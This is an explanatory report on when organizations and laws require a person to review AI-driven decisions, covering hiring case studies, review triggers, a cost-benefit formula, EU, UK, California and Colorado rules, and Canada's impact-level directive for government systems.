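# How organizations decide which AI decisions a person must review

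## What does it mean to keep a human reviewer on an AI decision?

Organizations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort job applications, price insurance, triage patients and assess claims for benefits. Some outputs take effect without anyone looking at them. Others go through human review, in which a person examines the output and can change or reject it, before or after it takes effect. A review trigger is a condition in a law or policy that makes this review mandatory. Many triggers concern consequential decisions, which materially affect a person's access to things such as work, credit, housing, health care or benefits. Lawmakers write some triggers, and others come from the supplier, which develops or sells the system, or the deployer, which uses it.

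### A hiring tool and the choices it forces

*Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, includes a case study of an employer's tool that scores each candidate red, amber or green and shows the hiring manager the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although the manager makes the red rejections, the ICO classes them as solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without what the law counts as meaningful human involvement. The manager was rubber-stamping, which means approving the tool's outputs without examining them independently.

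*Recruitment rewired* draws on conversations with more than 30 employers that spoke to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. These conversations were not an audit, and employers that volunteered may differ from others. Still, a heavy workload could easily lead to the habit. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles, and reading each for five minutes would take more than 800 hours.

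An employer that uses AI to screen job candidates has to choose which outputs a person reviews. Reviewing only the high scorers saves the most time, but it gives the least attention to rejected candidates, who have the most to lose from a mistake. A rejection is an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, ends or reduces something for the person concerned, and the ICO found the conflict between speed and real review sharpest for rejections. Employers also use yes-or-no "kill questions", for instance on the right to work in the UK. The ICO does not regard the result as a decision, because the software only enforces a fixed rule. By contrast, when Privacy International tried out two AI recruitment platforms in *Humanless Resources?*, the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

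The employer also has to choose when the review happens. A manager can check a rejection before it goes out or reopen it if the candidate complains, or an auditor can review it months later. Only the first option can prevent a wrong rejection from reaching the candidate. That is why the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, concentrates on real-time review in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

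The ICO contrasts the red-amber-green case with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides on each person. The recruiter's review counts as meaningful human involvement, which means that the reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result, though legal definitions vary in detail. The right reviewer also depends on the purpose of the review, so an employer that has not settled the purpose can easily appoint the wrong person. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, two executives at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, argue in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a check on accuracy needs someone who knows the subject, while a check made to satisfy a law needs someone who knows the law.

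### Forms of review

With sign-off before the decision, an output has no effect until a person approves it. The recruitment software company X0PA requires this approval at shortlisting and at final selection, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The framework covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks over several steps. One approval can cover several outputs. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy asks its user for permission to edit files, and that permission lasts for the session; permission to run a command can last for the whole project. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that more than one person should independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as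 those in disciplinary proceedings.

Review on appeal begins when the affected person objects. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the ICO tells candidates that they can contest an automated decision, explain their point of view and ask for a person to review it. Appeals create little review work for the deployer because most people never make one. They also depend on candidates knowing that software made the decision. The ICO found that many employers had not realized they were automating decisions, and so had not fully informed applicants.

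Sampling after the fact means that a reviewer examines a share of past decisions. The EDPS gives 10% of logged decisions as an example and wants the sample to include different outcomes. This matters in hiring, since a sample of only successful candidates would include no one who was wrongly rejected. Sampling mainly improves later decisions, and an applicant in the sample benefits only if the employer reopens the case.

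Some human reviewers monitor an AI system's overall behavior and can stop it, but do not examine each case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring example in which software scores recorded interviews. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, while a technician tracks accuracy and fairness measures across groups of applicants and can shut down the scoring module. The technician may see a pattern that no single file would reveal. Under the EDPS checklist, operators should be able to use this power, called "stop-the-line" authority, without fear of reprisal.

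### In, on and out of the loop

Much writing on the subject sorts these arrangements by where the person stands in relation to a "loop". Writers still mix different meanings of "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorizes the action; and in machine learning, the person's responses help train the model.

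Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify the reviewer's role by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process halts, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the output goes through anyway but the person could have intervened, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. A required approval is therefore a gate, however routine, and a 30-second window for a veto is a switch. The length of the delay doesn't affect the classification. If a deployer holds a day's outputs for checking and releases them the next morning, the reviewer can still act before they take effect. "Out of the loop" describes a system that runs without human involvement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, reserves it for situations where people lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to respond well.

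These labels describe a person's position in the process, not whether the person reads anything. By Baum and Laux's test, the manager with the red candidates was in the loop, assuming no rejection could go out without the manager's click, but the ICO found no meaningful involvement. Baum and Laux also disagree with the ICO about work done in advance. They accept limits that people set beforehand, and can later revise, as a form of on-the-loop control. The ICO does not count designing a scoring model as involvement in the model's decisions, because the design work ends long before any candidate applies.

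### What triggers a review

Deployers often combine forms of human review according to the stakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person approve each decision that exceeds a certain value or concerns vulnerable people, and that other decisions get lighter supervision. IMDA advises organizations to require approval for high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions, and to consider letting users add their own limits. Experience with the system can also matter. Almost all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated human approval as today's default, and many expected to relax it.

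Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), the UK's legal rules on automated decisions apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved. The rules would cover a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency on its own, or an insurer's system that sets premiums from drivers' social media posts.

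The main kinds of trigger are these:

| Trigger | A person must review when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of effect | a mistake could do serious harm | A chatbot directs customers to a form alone, but a person approves reimbursements, as in the IAPP article |
| Adverse direction | the output goes against the person concerned | A tool may advance an applicant alone, but a recruiter must confirm a rejection |
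| Low model confidence | there are signs that the output is unreliable | Poor interview audio prompts the manager to assess the applicant independently, as in Gaube and colleagues' hiring case |
| Novelty | the case does not fit the expected pattern | An official takes over a benefits claim when income records conflict with declared income, an example from the EDPS |
| Irreversibility | nobody can undo the action | An agent is about to delete data permanently, an example from IMDA |
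| Money value | the sum exceeds a set limit | An agent is about to make a payment above a preset amount, also from IMDA |
| Track record | the system has yet to earn trust | An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* would "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows |
| Legal duty | a statute demands it | A UK applicant contests an automated rejection and asks for human review |
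| Reserved professional act | only a qualified professional may take the step | A doctor must make the final treatment decision; IMDA comes close by listing final decisions in healthcare and law |

Unlike a money limit, confidence and novelty triggers work only if a person or the software detects that a case is unusual, and often this is left to the software. The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and proceed anyway unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case over.

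### The arithmetic of review

Whether review is worthwhile depends on what the reviewer does with right outputs as well as wrong ones. Suppose a person checks every output before it takes effect. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, and d the share of those that the reviewer corrects (the catch rate). If each correction prevents a harm L, review prevents an average harm of p·d·L per case.

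Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias. Let f be the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and M the harm each time. The average loss is then (1 − p)·f·M. Finally, every review costs c in staff time and delay. Together:

net gain per case = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c

In an illustrative case, a tool is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of its right outputs. Each error of either kind does $1,000 of harm, and each review costs $8. If the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong outputs, review prevents an average of $30 of harm per case, adds $19 through mistaken reversals and costs $8, for a net gain of $3. If the reviewer catches 40%, review prevents only $20 of harm and leaves the deployer $7 worse off per case than no review. The reviewer must catch 54% of the wrong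 outputs for review to break even.

Higher stakes do not necessarily make a weak reviewer worthwhile. If both harms are raised to $10,000, the reviewer with a 40% catch rate produces a gain of only $2. Below a catch rate of 38%, review in this example loses money however large the harms are, because the harm from mistaken reversals grows along with the harm prevented. But if a wrongful rejection costs $1,000 and wrongly reversing a rejection costs only $200, even the 40% reviewer produces a gain of about $8, which is one argument for reviewing adverse decisions first.

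Appealed decisions probably have a higher p, because people who object are more likely than average to have suffered an error, but part of the harm has already happened by the time anyone reviews the decision. The formula also leaves out what a deployer learns from corrections and any value people place on being heard by a person.

How much a human reviewer helps depends on the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches, which most policies never mention. There is good reason to doubt that this share is high. Reviewers may show automation bias, following an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it, or automation complacency, monitoring a system less closely because it is usually right. In a 2023 experiment cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

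Policies that measure reviewers at all may rely on the override rate, the share of all AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. IMDA recommends tracking it along with response times because a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. But the override rate is a poor substitute for the error detection rate. In the example, the reviewer who catches 60% of errors has an override rate of 4.9%, and so does one who catches 40%, wrongly overturns about 3% of correct outputs, and loses the deployer $17 per case. The EDPS checklist is an exception because it lists the error detection rate as a possible measure and suggests planting known anomalies to see how operators respond.

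### Risk criteria and liability criteria

A risk criterion triggers review based on how likely and how serious harm is, and on whether review would reduce it. A liability criterion triggers review based on who would be legally answerable, and on whether having a reviewer changes that. IMDA's list allows for both, since it includes irreversible actions and actions that "may trigger liability".

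## When does the law require a person to review an AI decision?

General laws on automated decisions use human review in two ways. Some give people the right to have a person review an adverse decision. Others apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they don't apply if an organization adds a genuine reviewer.

Many laws cover both human review before a decision and review on request afterward. Suppose an employer in the European Union (EU) uses software to score job applicants. Under the EU's rule on solely automated decisions, a rejected applicant can usually demand human review if nobody reviewed the applications before the rejections went out. If a recruiter genuinely reviewed every application first, the rule does not apply, and a rejected applicant cannot use it to get a second review even if the first was poor. Under Colorado's new law, a rejected applicant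 can ask for review even if a person made the decision, as long as an AI output influenced it.

The table compares five laws that apply across sectors. The EU has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their use. The UK has rewritten its version of the GDPR. California has added rules on automated decisions to its consumer privacy law, and the Colorado General Assembly has passed *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Some laws for single sectors are stricter, such as health insurance statutes that reserve certain denials for clinicians.

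| Law | Decisions covered | What triggers review | What counts as real review | What a real reviewer spares the organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A request from the person affected, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all the relevant data | The ban on such decisions, and the safeguards that come with its exceptions |
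| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Use of the system; no check of each decision, except for some biometric matches | Trained people with authority oversee the system and can disregard its outputs | Very little, since the duties apply even if a person decides |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | A request from the person affected | Meaningful human involvement, judged partly by how far the decision rests on profiling | The duties to inform people, hear them and offer review, and a limit on using sensitive data |
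| California's rules | Significant decisions without human involvement | An appeal, if the business offers one in place of an opt-out | A three-part test of knowledge, analysis and authority | All the rules on automated decisions |
| Colorado's Act | Consequential decisions that an AI output materially influences | A request after an adverse decision, where review is commercially reasonable | A trained person with authority weighs the primary evidence and does not default to the output | Nothing, unless evidence shows that the output did not materially influence the decision |

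### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

An organization can take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards.

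How much the contract ground allows depends on what "necessary" means. In guidelines finalized in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities read the word narrowly, but said that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without automated sifting. Under this reading, such an employer can justify rejecting applicants automatically, while one with 50 applicants would struggle to do so.

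Under the guidelines, an organization also cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and a person who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them does not count as human involvement. An Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of Uber's staff in a 2023 case about drivers' accounts. A breach of Article 22 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

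Article 22 has a gap when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks scores predicting whether people will repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the calculation, but SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it only supplied the score, while the bank made the decision.

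The Court held that the score could itself be the decision. It read "decision" broadly, and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Producing a score therefore falls under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the agency would owe none if it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The Court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects.

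As a result, a supplier's legal position depends partly on how its customers behave. If loan officers regularly depart from the score after looking at an applicant's finances, the bank may no longer be drawing strongly on it, in which case the agency's score is not a decision. If they almost never depart from it, the agency needs one of the three grounds for its own scoring. The Court did not say how often loan officers must depart from the score for it not to count as a decision. The ruling concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a company whose hiring software gives scores that employers nearly always follow.

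In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, in a separate bill from the one that later delayed parts of the AI Act. The new text would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The employer with 50 applicants could then justify automating its decisions much more easily, though applicants would keep their right to human intervention.

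### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for AI systems and the people responsible for them, but few for individual decisions. It lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires suppliers to design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

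Neither article requires a person to examine every application or loan. A bank could comply by having trained staff monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control. Someone who receives an adverse decision based on a listed system can ask for an explanation of the system's role, but the Act doesn't entitle them to have a person reconsider it.

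Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Adding a reviewer does not exempt a system. Software that checks a teacher's finished grades for departures from the teacher's usual pattern may qualify, while software that proposes grades for the teacher to check probably does not. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as performance at work. Tools that score job applicants do this, so few of them will be exempt.

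These duties were to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law passed in 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027. Until then, Article 22 remains the EU's main general rule on human review in hiring and lending.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 5, 2026. Anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must now consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

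The main change is that the UK has removed the general ban, so an organization can now take most significant decisions by software alone without proving that a contract, a law or explicit consent justifies it. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, as for any other processing. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion, the organization still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law.

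In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant solely automated decision. The organization must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Human review in the UK is therefore mostly a right that people use after the decision.

This changes the consequences for an employer whose reviewer rubber-stamps AI decisions. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study only glanced at the red-rated candidates. In the EU, the employer would have broken the ban unless it could show that one of the three grounds covered those rejections. In the UK, the rejections may well be lawful, but the employer owes every rejected candidate the safeguards. An employer that wrongly believes its manager is making the decisions will probably not provide them.

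The statute doesn't specify how much time or information a reviewer needs, though the ICO's draft guidance covers some of this. Article 22D also lets ministers change which decisions the rules cover, by making regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement and which decisions are significant. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, so it is less clear in the UK than in the EU when a supplier's score is itself a decision.

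### California

California's rules take effect on January 1, 2027, and apply more narrowly than Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two for the IAPP. California's rules apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds: annual revenue above about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care.

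Even then, the rules apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyze it along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

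The rules on automated decisions do not apply to a business whose reviewers meet all three conditions. It does not have to tell people about the tool in advance, explain the output on request or let people opt out. The glancing manager would fail the second condition for the red candidates but might meet it for the green ones. The rules could therefore apply to a hiring tool when it rejects people but not when it advances them.

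The test sets no minimum time for a review. A reviewer with 40 seconds per file could know the tool well and have full authority, so any dispute would be about whether 40 seconds is enough to "review and analyze" anything. A business that wants to rely on the exemption would be wise to keep records of what its reviewers looked at.

If nobody is sufficiently involved, the business must normally offer either an opt-out or an appeal. People who opt out have their case decided by another process instead of the tool. An appeal comes after the tool's decision and goes to a person with authority to overturn it.

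There is a large exception for hiring and admissions. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a business does not have to offer either protection if it uses the tool only to assess a person's ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A California applicant rejected by software alone may therefore have a right to information about the tool but no right to human review. This exception makes review depend on whether the tool works, which is closer to a risk criterion than most of the law described here. But a tool can work well on average and still be wrong about a particular applicant, who may then have no right to ask a person to review the decision.

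### Colorado's right to review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement dates from May 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The new Act covers organizations of any size, including nonprofits. Its list of fields is longer than California's, adding insurance, essential government services and public benefits.

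The Act applies when an AI output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending a result. The Act can still apply when a person makes the final decision.

People can ask for human review after an adverse decision, which includes a refusal, or a price or other term so much worse than similar customers receive that it is likely to seriously limit access. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the tool's output, and have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors. Suppliers must provide instructions for this review where it applies. These requirements are demanding on paper, but they do not require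 the reviewer to be someone other than the original decision-maker.

The right's weak point is that a deployer must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act's definitions do not explain. A large number of applications alone is a poor reason for an employer to call review unaffordable, unless a large share of applicants appeal, because review on request takes much less time than reviewing everything. At the ICO's company with 10,000 applicants, if 5% of those rejected asked for review and each review took half an hour, the work would take about 250 hours, compared with more than 800 for reading every application.

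The Colorado General Assembly also excluded whole areas of activity:

- fraud prevention and identity checks
- controls against money laundering and terrorist financing
- sanctions compliance, apart from some uses of facial recognition
- cybersecurity
- advertising, search and content moderation
- tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to review.

Some of these make sense as low-stakes work, but others do not. If a fraud model blocks a bank customer's account, the customer may be unable to pay rent, and the Act gives them no right to review. Secrecy is a likely reason, since another part of the Act waives disclosures that would compromise programs against fraud and money laundering. That is a fair argument against explaining a fraud model to a suspected fraudster, but a much weaker one against having a bank employee look at the case again. The EU's AI Act has a similar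 gap, because its entry on creditworthiness leaves out systems that detect financial fraud. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion, although a law can authorize automated fraud checks.

The exclusion for summaries may matter more as employers use language models to summarize applications. A summary that omits a candidate's main qualification can hurt the candidate as much as a low score, but the Act requires review only for the score.

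### Colorado's hiring example

The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules under the Act on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that an output influenced a decision if the output ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision.

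The rules apply this to a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The steps are as follows:

1. The tool produces a score about a person, and the decision concerns employment, so the Act could apply.
2. The manager saw the score while deciding. The state therefore presumes that it influenced the decision, even though the manager did much else.
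3. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of the manager's review. Useful evidence includes an independent look at substantial information other than the score, enough time to do this, authority to carry it out, and knowledge of the subject.
4. If the rebuttal succeeds, the score did not materially influence the decision and the Act's duties do not apply to it. If it fails, a rejected candidate can request review.

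An employer whose manager simply picks the tool's first-ranked candidate, and considers no other evidence, has no rebuttal. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, warns that "a human made the final call" is not a rebuttal by itself.

Once the Act applies, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days of rejecting a candidate. A candidate who asks for human review must receive a confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45. AI may not assist in that review.

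The listed evidence an employer can use includes decisions that went against the AI output. Such decisions show that a manager was willing to disagree, but a manager who independently agrees with an accurate tool will have few of them to show. The override rate is flawed for the same reason.

Timing is also a problem, because the employer has to give notice before using a covered tool but often won't know until afterwards whether its evidence is good enough. A cautious employer will post the notice anyway, which takes little effort because a prominent public notice is sufficient. It can then save its rebuttal for disputes over human review, the more burdensome duty.

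Business groups opposed the presumption while the rules were in draft. An October version presumed that a tool's output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the final decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this confused correlation with causation, because the presumption would also apply to a trained reviewer who reached the tool's conclusion independently. In August, the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had listed agreement between reviewer and tool as one of several factors to weigh.

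The objection has some force, because a presumption based on seeing the output, as in the wording Staney quotes, also covers a reviewer who decides independently. But only the employer has the records, so it is reasonable to ask the employer to produce them. Being covered by the Act also doesn't mean that anyone has been found to discriminate. A careful employer would mostly face extra paperwork, which would also help it pass California's test.

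Crenshaw is less convincing on review after an adverse decision. The Chamber argues in its letter that the draft rule for this review is stricter than the Act, which it says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the Act's definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the AI's output.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

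Colorado's Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state cannot enforce it yet. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, arguing that it violates free speech, interferes with interstate commerce, is too vague and denies equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side in April 2026.

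The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of April 27 bars the attorney general from beginning enforcement or an investigation under the 2024 law or a replacement passed in the same session. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. If the 28 days run from November 19, the deadline is December 17, but it may be later because Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final.

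Staney describes enforcement as on hold until two weeks after the judge rules on that request. The order gives companies more protection than that, because it bars enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling. The attorney general therefore could not wait for the pause to end and then pursue an employer for ignoring review requests in January. The candidates who made those requests could not sue under the Act either, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

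Even without the order, early enforcement would probably be light. The Act gives companies 60 days to correct violations, and the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objected that this statement is not binding and asked for a delay of at least a year or, failing that, a staged start. Under the staged start, the duty to provide meaningful human review would have been among the first to apply.

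## How do government agencies decide which decisions an official must make?

Governments also write rules for their own use of AI, and Canada has published the most detailed set. Most federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It sorts automated systems into four impact levels and requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest levels.

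Canada's directive on automated decisions covers a system even when an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, which is one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. This covers systems that only give an officer a score or a summary, and those that estimate whether a transaction is fraudulent. Colorado's Act excludes both summaries and fraud prevention. Canada's directive excludes calculations and clear legal rules that take no judgment to apply, such as a minimum age. It also doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency, so it doesn't cover many tax decisions.

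### From questionnaire to impact level

A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use. The current scoring rules, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, work like this:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk. The points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.
2. It answers 41 questions about safeguards, which give a mitigation score of at most 77.
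3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Below that line it deducts nothing.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, sets the level.

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Human role | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None required | Nobody in particular |
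| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | None required | Nobody in particular |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | People intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Same as Level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet |

The last two columns come from the directive's April 2023 version. The Secretariat has since amended the text, but in its 2026 scoring guide, how much humans are involved still depends on the level, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the same rule for the top two levels.

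The 2023 text doesn't explain what the person at Level III has to do before deciding. The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that people review the system's outputs for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override them. It also proposed that departments record overrides and use them to find faults.

### Scoring a work permit tool

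Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department, has published several assessments. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) cover two tools that sort applications for work permits from people already in Canada and approve the eligibility of routine applicants. The tools follow rules that staff wrote and use no machine learning. The answers earned 52 points:

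| Topic | What the department answered | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for automation | Without the tools, service would not be timely or efficient | 2 |
| Risk profile | Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3); very high stakes (4) | 7 |
| Type of decision | Immigration services | 1 |
| Role of the system | Partial automation (2); judgment or discretion involved (4); work a person would not otherwise do (2); developed by another part of the department (4) | 12 |
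| Reversibility and duration | Reversible (1); effects may last months or longer (2) | 3 |
| Effects | "Little to no impact" on rights, dignity and privacy, health, economic interests or the environment (1 each) | 5 |
| Data | Personal information, several sources, links to other computer systems and similar answers | 22 |

The maximum score at the time appears to have been 126, as given in an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Out of 126, 52 points is 41%, which is Level II, so the directive did not require an official to make the decision.

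The safeguards earned 35 of 46 points, or 76%, two points short of qualifying for the 15% deduction. The deduction would have lowered the raw score to 44.2 points, which is still Level II. A newer tool for extending study permits did qualify, with 58 points for risk and 69 for safeguards, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). On the current scale, the deduction lowers its risk score from 34% to 29%, so it also stays at Level II.

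The deduction can move a system just inside Level III down to Level II. Suppose a benefits system has a raw score of 95, or 56%. With 61 points for safeguards, it stays at Level III, and an official must make every final decision. One more point lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, and the software may decide alone. Any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 can drop a level this way, though a wrong decision would affect the claimant just as much.

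A reasonable argument for giving credit for safeguards is that good ones should make errors rarer, and a reviewer adds less when errors are rarer. But the credited safeguards include consultations, audit trails and privacy measures, none of which shows how often the system is wrong. An audit trail, for example, does little to prevent a mistake, though it may help a claimant prove one afterward.

The weighting of the questions is a bigger weakness. Questions about impact, including reversibility and duration, carry at most 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for data. The type of decision adds up to 8 more, so a system with the worst possible answers on impact and decision type would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need another 27 from other topics to be sure of reaching Level III. Most systems will get some of those points, as the work permit tools did, but the score still depends heavily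 on where the data comes from.

Departments also score themselves, and they have a reason to prefer a low level, since Level III requires more training and the deputy head's approval. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious when the question is about a safeguard, but when it is about a risk, not knowing about a danger lowers the score. Publishing the answers offers some protection, because anyone can check them and recalculate the score.

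### Software that can approve but not refuse

The work permit tools can find an applicant eligible, but they can't find anyone ineligible or recommend a refusal. An officer fully assesses any application the tools don't approve. When a tool does find an applicant eligible, an officer still checks admissibility, which covers matters such as criminal records and security, and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the tool's finding on eligibility, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

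IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists similar tools for visitor visas and for sponsoring a spouse. In two programs, the electronic travel authorization and one set up as a temporary measure for emergency travel from Ukraine, the software itself makes the final approval for some applicants. The ban on automatic refusals covers the department's models generally. IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the minister, says they are used to approve straightforward cases, "never to automatically refuse applicants".

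The rule at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) that only an officer can refuse an applicant is the clearest published example of requiring human review when a decision would go against someone. The rule appears to be the department's own, because at least four of the seven assessments listed in IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a written reply for Parliament, were at Level II, where Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making would also let software refuse people. Requiring an officer protects applicants from wrongful refusals, which are more damaging than wrongful approvals. It also helps the department's legal position, since refused applicants are the ones who go to the Federal Court.

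The rule also lowers the score. IRCC rated the effects on applicants as "little to no impact" because the tools only sort applications and approve eligibility. That fairly describes what the software decides, but it leaves out the people whose files are not routine. They wait for an officer, and can lose a job or miss a term of study because of the delay. A trigger based on refusals does not cover these delays.

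Sorting may also influence the officer. IRCC trains its officers to ignore the triage result, but in the work permit program they receive a spreadsheet that shows it. For study permit extensions, the department takes the better precaution of keeping the tool's rules and analysis from officers. Even so, an officer assessing eligibility from scratch can probably guess that the tool did not approve the file. That guess shouldn't affect the decision much, because IRCC expects officers to approve most of the files that its visitor record tool refers to them.

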